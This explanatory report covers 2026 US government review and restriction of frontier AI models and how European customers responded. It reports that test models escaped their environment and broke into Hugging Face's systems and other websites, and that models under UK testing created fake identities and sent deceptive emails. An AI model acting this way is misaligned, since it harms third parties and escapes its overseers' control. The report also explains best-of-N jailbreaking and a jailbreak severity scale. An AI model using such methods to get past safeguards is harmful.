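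Anthropic says CAISI thought highly of both the original and the new safeguards on Fable 5. If so, Commerce restricted the model because of a reported failure in safeguards that its own testers at CAISI thought highly of. The public record does not show whether Lutnick asked for the testers' opinion before he sent the order.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

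### What Anthropic promised

The law firm Spencer Fane lists three commitments from Lutnick's June 30 letter in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic described four commitments in more detail:

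- **Earlier access.** Selected government bodies can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, if the model is a material advance in an area relevant to national security. Anthropic's staff will work alongside them.
- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for testing. It will also send officials its reports on threats before publishing them.
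- **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other labs on voluntary security and evaluation rules for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already been letting US agencies test its models before release for nearly two years, and those agencies had helped test Fable 5. That testing did not prevent the June order, so more testing may not prevent another. It would help if officials raised their objections during testing rather than after launch, when hundreds of millions of people could already be using the model.

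The commitments are also less voluntary than they look, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The letter also didn't bind other labs or protect customers. Anthropic asked for regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, with protections against arbitrary decisions.

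### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Anthropic proposes four criteria:

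| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other available tools can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | Success on the first or second try |
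| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain is scored first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Otherwise, the four scores together give a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but cannot lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix is likely soon.

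Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. Assuming nothing else could find the flaw at that time, a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been a large gain in capability. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

Amazon's finding would probably score zero on the scale as well, judging by Anthropic's comparison tests. An official who accepted both the scale and the tests would have had little reason to restrict Fable 5 over that finding alone. But the officials worried that worse jailbreaks might follow, and the scale rates only known jailbreaks.

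Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools has another weakness. Whenever a lab releases a stronger model, or publishes one for anyone to download, similar jailbreaks of every other model score as less severe. Attackers could become steadily more dangerous while each new jailbreak still scored low. Measuring against a fixed level of danger would avoid this, but a lab might then have to withdraw a model for giving help that attackers could get elsewhere.

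The draft also does not specify what the government would do. Anthropic promised to begin deploying defences immediately once it confirmed a jailbreak in the most severe class, and to monitor the main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. It did not propose a score below which officials would leave a model on the market.

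## US government review before launch, June to December 2026

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed an executive order on testing models before release. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. OpenAI was ready to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, before the 60 days were up, so the company and the government had to improvise.

### The order of June 2

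Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Section 3 of the signed order, printed in the Federal Register, sets out how a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the classified test and its threshold, and the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. Only cyber capabilities count, so the label would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

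Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that a lab may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), noted that the secrecy gives the government some room to widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

The same agencies had to design the voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can give the government the 30 days of early access, ask officials whether a model still in development is covered, and help them choose the trusted partners. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that the order contains no criteria for choosing these partners.

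The public may have to wait more than 30 days for a model because the partners get it first. Suppose a lab has a model ready on September 1 and gives the government the full 30 days. The partners get the model on October 1, and if the lab wants them to have two weeks with it, the public gets it on October 15. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' early access should last. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider building the government's 30 days into their release schedules.

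Section 3 of the order states that it authorises no mandatory licence, but the order doesn't ban licensing under other laws. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic therefore didn't contradict the text of the order, though it fitted badly with the idea of a voluntary scheme. Section 5 also rules out any new rights enforceable in court, so a lab that the government kept waiting could not sue under the order.

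Parts of the order were meant to help defenders directly. It directed CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The maintainers who had asked Anthropic to slow down might have welcomed the clearinghouse.

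### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

Google and Microsoft had agreed in May, before the order, to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. By June 24 the White House was pressing Meta to do the same (Hale, 2026, *White House calls on Meta to submit AI models for review*).

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, it did not expect the government to require approval of each customer or limit the launch to around 20 of them.

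Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Altman also spoke on June 24 to Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

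On June 26 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, through its API and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI gave officials the customers' names and officials gave feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Officials seem to have been able to veto customers. OpenAI said publicly only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Altman told staff in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Altman had less reason to be diplomatic with staff, and Axios also reported that the government had approved the participants.

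The limits covered all three versions of the model: Sol (the strongest), Terra, and Luna (the cheapest). All three showed strong gains on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, when they had more time to reason. These gains suggest a reason to limit even Terra, which OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described as competitive with GPT-5.5, a model already on sale.

OpenAI and the officials also seem to have judged danger by different standards. On another test of writing exploits, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much text. That was a reason for caution for officials who used Mythos as their standard. OpenAI used its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities whose highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". It placed Sol below that level because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers,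 the model found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack on its own.

OpenAI agreed to the request because it thought this was the best way to get the model to everyone within weeks. It also wanted to help the administration develop a repeatable process for later models. It objected to making this kind of access the "long-term default", because that would keep the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. But OpenAI had its own safety reason for a gradual release, since benchmarks can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

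CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer its questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the launch, and late that night OpenAI announced that the model would be released publicly on July 9 (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). The public had waited 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for. Holmberg's (2026) report for the German broadcaster DW, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, gave the same date and did not mention a later one for Europe.

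OpenAI's customers lost much less than Anthropic's had. They waited 13 days for a new model and could keep using GPT-5.5 in the meantime. Anthropic's customers lost a model that some had already begun to build on, and the public version stayed offline for almost three weeks.

### Is the review a licence?

A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI permission, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any tests or meetings with government experts are voluntary.

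Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States had been running an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules, no firm limits on state power and no public transparency. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime".

Critics disagree with the White House mainly over what happens to a lab that refuses. No statute required OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so the White House was probably right about the law. But on June 12 Anthropic had not agreed to withdraw its models, and Lutnick's order arrived that afternoon. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the order an implicit threat to every future frontier model, and the think tank was certain that OpenAI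 had taken note.

Fear of the same treatment can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had begun working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the order. Fear better explains why OpenAI accepted customer-by-customer approval, which it had not expected and openly disliked. The White House would have a stronger case if a lab refused such a request, launched anyway and suffered no penalty.

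A formal licensing system would normally give labs a published standard, a deadline for the decision, reasons for any refusal and a right to appeal. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warned that, without published criteria or an appeal, the government could favour some companies and leave the rest no legal recourse.

The Center for American Progress described two hypothetical cases. In one, a president names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. In the other, he holds back a company's model while a rival in which his family has invested goes ahead. The centre opposes the administration, but it accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done something similar. It objected to the lack of rules that would let anyone tell a legitimate restriction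 from a corrupt one.

The government's best argument for review before launch is that it gives labs time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use them, and gives agencies time to patch their own systems. Some secrecy may help as well, since adversaries would learn from a published test what the government was worried about, and labs could train their models to score just below the threshold. This is a reason to keep the test secret, but it hardly justifies withholding the deadline, the name of the deciding official or how to appeal.

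Critics of the improvised system also disagree about what should replace it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, expected the system to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. By contrast, an article in War on the Rocks proposed a standing body of the kind that the June 2 order was written to avoid. It argued that unpredictable pauses push developers, businesses and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quoted a critic who called the June shutdown the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the launch.

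### The unpublished framework

The 60-day deadline passed on August 1. On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been finished on time but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. The order classified the cyber test but not the framework. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

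Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. On August 4, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

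What the public knows of the framework comes from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected their accounts:

- It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither term had a clear definition.
- Companies should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch.
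- Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review, without a single agency in charge.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the lab's own employees have limited access to it.

Even companies at the briefing still had questions about how to approach the government, how long a review would take and who would see their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

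The limit on employees' access may matter more than the 30 days. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was an unreleased model that OpenAI has never named. A review that covers only public release would miss harm a model does while it is still in the lab. Keeping staff away from the model for a month would reduce that risk, but it would also stop the lab from using its best model in its own research.

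Testing also carries risks. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safety classifiers. A government that wants to test dangerous models therefore needs a secure place to do so.

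Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Companies trying to catch up with the leaders may benefit because they would face fewer delays, although some fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. The gap is odd from a security standpoint, because published weights cannot be recalled, and so checks before release matter most for these models. A voluntary American scheme would probably not have reached the Chinese labs that publish many of the strongest open-weight models, but it could have covered American companies that publish theirs.

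CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. In October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, but the framework was still not public on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

Conner also asked whether the framework prevents labs from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, a lab could not let the UK's AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office examine a model during the American review. It would have to go through the reviews one after another and launch later, or launch in the United States first. Ropes & Gray saw a similar problem for labs based outside the United States, whose governments may not want them to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

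### GPT-6 Astra and the launches that followed

After GPT-5.6, Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, and disclosed this on July 21. OpenAI's next major launch took longer, mostly for internal reasons.

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. The company slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, which suggests that officials had not asked for it. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which added to the delay.

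By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests by experts in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, turned them into a complete attack and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI still judged its safeguards good enough for release. In tests that used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

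The launch came in stages, and a small group of testers got the full cyber features first. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name those organisations, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. The government was therefore one of the model's first users as well as a possible reviewer.

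On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations. It promised access within days to paying ChatGPT users and to developers using its own API or Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. For ordinary customers, Astra could review code and write patches but refused to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw was real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave no separate release dates for Europe or any other region. Business customers could still get the model at different times, because Enterprise accounts had no access until an administrator turned it on.

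Fable 5 had also returned everywhere at once on July 1. In these launches, when customers got access depended on vetting and account type much more than on country. This helped ordinary subscribers in Europe, who had once waited months for some features. European companies that wanted the strongest cyber tools benefited less, because they now had to get onto a list.

The launch of Astra is some evidence for the White House's claim that companies make these decisions, because OpenAI delayed the model under its own policy and then chose its own release stages. But it was a weak test, because OpenAI was already being more cautious than in June, so officials had less to ask for. At the end of September the company postponed another model over security concerns, according to Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026). By then its models had also broken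 into commercial and government websites during training and testing.

OpenAI had promised in August to work with "governments, safety institutes, and civil society" on models like Astra. Whether a lab can keep such a promise to foreign governments depends partly on the answer to Conner's question about sharing.

### What labs asked Congress for

The labs wanted a more predictable process, and they needed Congress to create one. OpenAI's policy blueprint called for more transparency and a stronger CAISI, according to the commentary *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

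A deadline like this would protect labs from an endless review, which the June 2 order does not do once a lab has agreed to wait. But the rule would then depend on CAISI having enough staff and equipment to finish its reviews in time. If five labs each submitted a model in the same month, an understaffed CAISI might finish two reviews and let the other three models through unexamined. The institute thought that, with only about five frontier labs, the government could assess models faster and more independently than the new private assessors that the framework relied on.

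Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model, but only after convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company proposed this in a draft bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Such a law would probably have kept Fable 5 online in June, because officials would have struggled to present their worry that a worse jailbreak might follow Amazon's as an imminent catastrophe. The draft appeals to Anthropic's customers for this reason, but critics of the draft object that evidence of a model's danger may emerge only after someone has used it to do harm. A court also needs time to hear a case. A lab that loses can switch off a hosted model, but open weights would already have spread by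 then.

The Center for American Progress preferred to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overrule the restriction. Under this plan the model could be off the market while judges deliberate, whereas under Anthropic's it would stay on sale. The choice depends on whether one fears a dangerous model or a government that abuses its power more. In early August lawmakers were also considering the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight to a civilian agency. Representative Lori Trahan, its co-sponsor, argued that the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

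Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but neither requires state approval before a launch. These duties are easier to combine with federal review than a second approval would be, and OpenAI used SB 53 as a model for its blueprint. The Trump administration nevertheless wants a single national standard. According to Ropes & Gray, it ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI rules, and in March 2026 it recommended that Congress set a national standard. The June 2 order did not mention state law. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, but after criticism the company conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

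## How business customers outside the United States responded

None of these proposals would give customers abroad a right to keep using an American model, so those customers had to decide for themselves how much to rely on one. They had seen the risk in the June shutdown, which had done most of them little harm.

### What customers lost in June

Gartner, which advises companies on technology, judged in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* that the immediate impact on organisations was limited, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic switched it off and older Claude models kept working. But Gartner also called the order the first time a government had blocked access to a live foundation model, and told all its clients to prepare for more such interventions.

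Chandler (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that some British firms had already begun building on Fable 5 and probably had to go back to earlier models. The evidence of serious disruption is thin, because Chandler's main source, Mark Boost, runs a London cloud company that competes with American ones, and even he mostly described what "may have" happened.

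The same order would have done far more damage if companies had already been using the model for a year. Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers, and it said its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could simply cut off access.

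Customers could also fall back on Opus 4.8, but only because the order named just two models rather than everything Anthropic sells.

### Several suppliers, some of them Chinese

In the week after the order, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision, a French data analytics company, told Marchandon for *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* that they were already using a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Their companies had several suppliers before June, though the order may have pushed them to diversify further.

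Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, as well as Nemotron from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Renault listed Google, Microsoft, DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral among its suppliers, but said it was not yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way. A company may therefore find it harder to do without one supplier than its long list of suppliers suggests.

Having several suppliers helps less if they are all American. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 1 percent chance per year of cutting a company off for its own reasons. If those decisions are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. But if there is also a 1 percent chance that the US government restricts all three at once, that chance rises to slightly above 1 percent. These percentages are invented, but they show why adding a fourth American supplier would hardly reduce the risk, while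 running a model on the company's own servers would.

Open-weight models appeal to these customers largely because a company can run them on its own computers, without sending data abroad, and nobody can switch them off remotely. Orange said its infrastructure could run all of them, including the Chinese ones, and compared this to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. Orange would still depend on the developer for newer versions. Chandler also noted that the US government was considering blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies, so a European manufacturer with a large American business could be exchanging one political risk for another.

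Octave Klaba, chief executive of the French cloud company OVHcloud, called European open models unimpressive and said that only Chinese ones were left. He was exaggerating, since Siemens also uses Nvidia's Nemotron, but European companies that want a strong model of their own have few choices.

Cost is another reason to use several models. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and agents use many tokens on long tasks. Orange expected executives to be "obsessed with cost per token" by the end of the year. A firm that moves routine work to a cheap open-weight model may be doing so more to save money than to prepare for another shutdown.

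Few of these companies wanted Europe to supply everything itself. Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens' industrial software and automation business, rejected autarky (economic self-sufficiency) outright and said people often confuse it with sovereignty. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable", according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, told Raconteur that such firms had a point, but that supporters of buying European would accept some short-term pain because more demand would let European suppliers grow and become competitive.

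### Preferences changed more than purchases

By autumn, surveys in Germany showed that companies had become warier of American AI. Bitkom, a trade association for digital companies, found that 41 percent would prefer to use AI from the United States, down from 51 percent a year earlier, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Bitkom-Umfrage* (2026). The share preferring French AI rose from 38 to 46 percent, and 96 percent favoured German AI (companies could evidently name more than one country).

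Bitkom questioned 603 companies between early July and mid-August, soon after Fable 5 came back. The shutdown may explain part of the fall, but Europeans had other reasons to distrust Washington. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, mentions unexpected tariffs and the demand that Denmark surrender Greenland. The preference for Chinese AI also fell, from 18 to 12 percent, and 64 percent of companies would not accept a drawback such as a higher price or fewer features to get German AI.

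The models companies actually used had changed much less. Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026), a September report, found that only 2 percent of German companies that use AI used DeepSeek and 1 percent used Qwen, and that American providers were extending their lead. Startups were an exception. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported in December that one in five German startups used Chinese models. Startups often build their products directly on a model, so a cheap one that they can modify is probably worth more to them than to an established firm.

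Companies also kept spending on AI. Bitkom's *28,7 Milliarden Euro für KI* (2026) forecast that the German AI market would grow by 48 percent in 2026 and that spending on generative AI would double to €11.5 billion. This suggests that the June order didn't frighten German companies away from AI, though the totals don't show which suppliers received the money.

The same gap between preferences and purchases exists in cloud computing, where 91 percent of German companies want German providers but 71 percent buy from American ones, according to *Cloud-Paradox* (2026). Usage figures show no sign that labs had lost many customers in Germany by autumn, although a lab that read only the preference surveys would expect to lose many across Europe.

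### What customers want in a contract

Most contracts between labs and companies are private, so what is known about the terms customers seek comes mainly from advisers' recommendations and customers' public statements. Gartner told clients to check every AI contract for clauses on model availability and force majeure, which excuses a supplier when events outside its control prevent it from delivering. It said most business contracts did not account for the possibility that a government might suspend a model.

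The table shows what a lab would have to do to meet six common requests, and how much meeting each one would have helped a European user of Fable 5 in June.

| Term | What the lab has to do | Effect in June |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal | Warn customers a set time before it removes a model | Almost none, because the order took effect immediately |
| Named fallback model | Keep a particular older model available for the customer's work | Useful, because the order did not cover older models |
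| Data residency | Store or process data in a named region | None, because the order restricted the model |
| Short data retention | Delete prompts and answers quickly, or never store them | None |
| Local hosting | Let the customer or a local company run the model | Depends on whether they already hold the weights and may use them |
| Right to leave | Let the customer end the contract and take its data elsewhere | None that night, but it makes a later move cheaper |

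A lab can promise notice of its own decisions, such as retiring an old model, but not of an order it doesn't know is coming. In June, Anthropic could have offered at most to tell customers as soon as the law allowed.

A named fallback model is easier to promise, but switching to it automatically can cause problems. Gartner advised customers to decide what to do for each kind of work rather than accept Anthropic's default. An older model will probably be good enough to translate internal memos. But if an agent approves insurance claims, a weaker model might make different mistakes or handle safety rules and tools differently, so the insurer may prefer to pause the agent and have people take over. Gartner told companies to list everything that depended on the model, starting with the most critical and most autonomous work.

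The right to leave a supplier doesn't help customers much if leaving is expensive. Boost complained about high fees for moving data out of American clouds and about systems that don't work together. He has an interest in getting customers to switch, but the problem is real for any company that has built its software around one supplier. ChapsVision's standard was to have a credible alternative ready if a key service is cut, which means testing the alternative in advance.

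### Thirty days or none

The clearest conflict between a lab and its customers was over Anthropic's rule of keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. The rule overrode the zero data retention agreements that many banks, hospitals and law firms had, and it also applied on other companies' clouds, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned. Customers without such agreements saw no change.

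Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one technique, best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. Suppose each version has a 1 percent chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

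1 − 0.99^300

or about 95 percent. A system that checks each request and then forgets it sees only isolated attempts, nearly all of them failures. One that keeps the requests can notice that the same person has tried 300 times.

By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the data. A small group of approved reviewers could, but only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged something. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the records stayed with the cloud company.

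A day after the launch, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was restricting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined Anthropic's data retention rule. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explained that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years and an investigation might expose Microsoft's data to a rival.

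Microsoft warned organisations using its online services that a model's developer may process the data it retains outside their geographic boundaries. A European customer that switched on Fable 5 could therefore lose the European data residency Microsoft had promised. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that retention by a supplier is also awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

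Keeping the records for a shorter period would not have settled the conflict, because the customers needed nobody else to hold them. But Anthropic only needed the records to exist for a while, so both sides could have what they wanted if the customers kept the records themselves.

In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposed Private Safety Processing, which keeps content on infrastructure the customer controls while automated systems look for patterns across requests. According to OpenAI, it receives only a signal giving the type of risk, and its staff can't read the content even when the system flags it. The Next Web noted that outsiders could not yet check this claim because OpenAI had not published the technical details.

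OpenAI also had a commercial motive. The Wall Street Journal saw its announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that its rule "will be unpopular" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

Anthropic announced a similar system in September, after working on it with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. This suits law firms whose rules forbid outsiders from seeing clients' documents. Anthropic gave up holding the records, but The Stack pointed out that customers still had to store data that Anthropic's systems could monitor.

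The design works well against a thief with a stolen password, because the real customer wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, since the attacker would then be reviewing the alerts. Anthropic keeps other defences for that case, including its safety classifiers.

Smaller companies may also find these systems a burden. Anthropic charges nothing for its system, but customers who store the records in their own accounts pay their cloud company for the storage. OpenAI requires customers to set up their own storage and meet other technical conditions. Most of the companies Anthropic named as helping with the design were American, including the largest US banks. A medium-sized European hospital may not have their bargaining power or their engineers.

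According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default for Fable 5 and its two successors in late November. Eligible customers could use these models with zero retention for their own internal work until the new system was ready. Anthropic could change or withdraw this arrangement, so a regulated firm that relied on it had only a temporary solution to the conflict.

### Local data, local clouds and local partners

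Labs and cloud companies have several answers to European worries about dependence. The simplest is regional processing, which keeps a customer's data on computers in Europe. This can help customers comply with privacy law and their own rules, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the order applied wherever a customer's data was. A French bank with all its records in Frankfurt would still have lost access.

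Another option is a cloud run by a local company. In May, Google Cloud agreed with the French defence company Thales to offer a "sovereign cloud" in Germany, and made a similar deal with Telefónica in Spain, according to Raconteur. A local operator can control who enters the data centre, who sees the data and who holds the encryption keys. But if the cloud only passes requests to a model that an American lab runs, the lab can still cut off access.

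A local operator with its own copy of the weights would be in a stronger position, because it could physically keep running the model. It is less clear whether that would be lawful, though continuing to use a copy delivered earlier is not obviously an export or a transfer. An operator with American business might stop anyway, much as Anthropic did, to avoid the risk of prosecution. Labs also have good reasons to be careful about sharing the weights of their best models, since thieves and hostile governments would want them.

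The consultancy Capgemini told Marchandon that most AI providers were adapting their offers to go beyond remote access because the European market was too large to lose, though this work was unfinished. Gomez, the head of the Canadian lab Cohere, called many such offers "sovereignty washing" in *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech*. He sells a competing product, but he sensibly asks whether the customer controls the infrastructure and whether a company from the customer's own country runs it. A customer worried about a repeat of June's events should also ask who can withdraw the model.

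Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* on June 29, the day before the order ended. Moving Anthropic's offices or servers to Europe would not have exempted Fable 5 from the order, because Anthropic would have needed a licence to send the model there. A European base might help with later models if Anthropic also trained them there, but the company would have to move researchers and computing power as well.

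Of these options, only a model that the customer can already run without the lab's help clearly passes the June test. For most companies this means an open-weight model, which may be weaker than the one they lost.

### Governments speaking for their firms

European governments also tried to get the order changed. On June 14 the European Commission said that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Anthropic's shutdown affected Americans too, so the controls were at first less discriminatory in practice than on paper. On June 26, American companies and agencies began to regain access to Mythos 5, but foreign partners did not.

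Britain asked for an exemption and Trump refused. EU and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but Chandler reported on June 22 that Washington had made no commitment. Eight days later Lutnick withdrew the order for everyone. American companies had also lobbied, and Anthropic had built its new classifier, so it is hard to tell whether the European requests made any difference. No ally obtained an exemption that would protect its firms from a similar order in the future.

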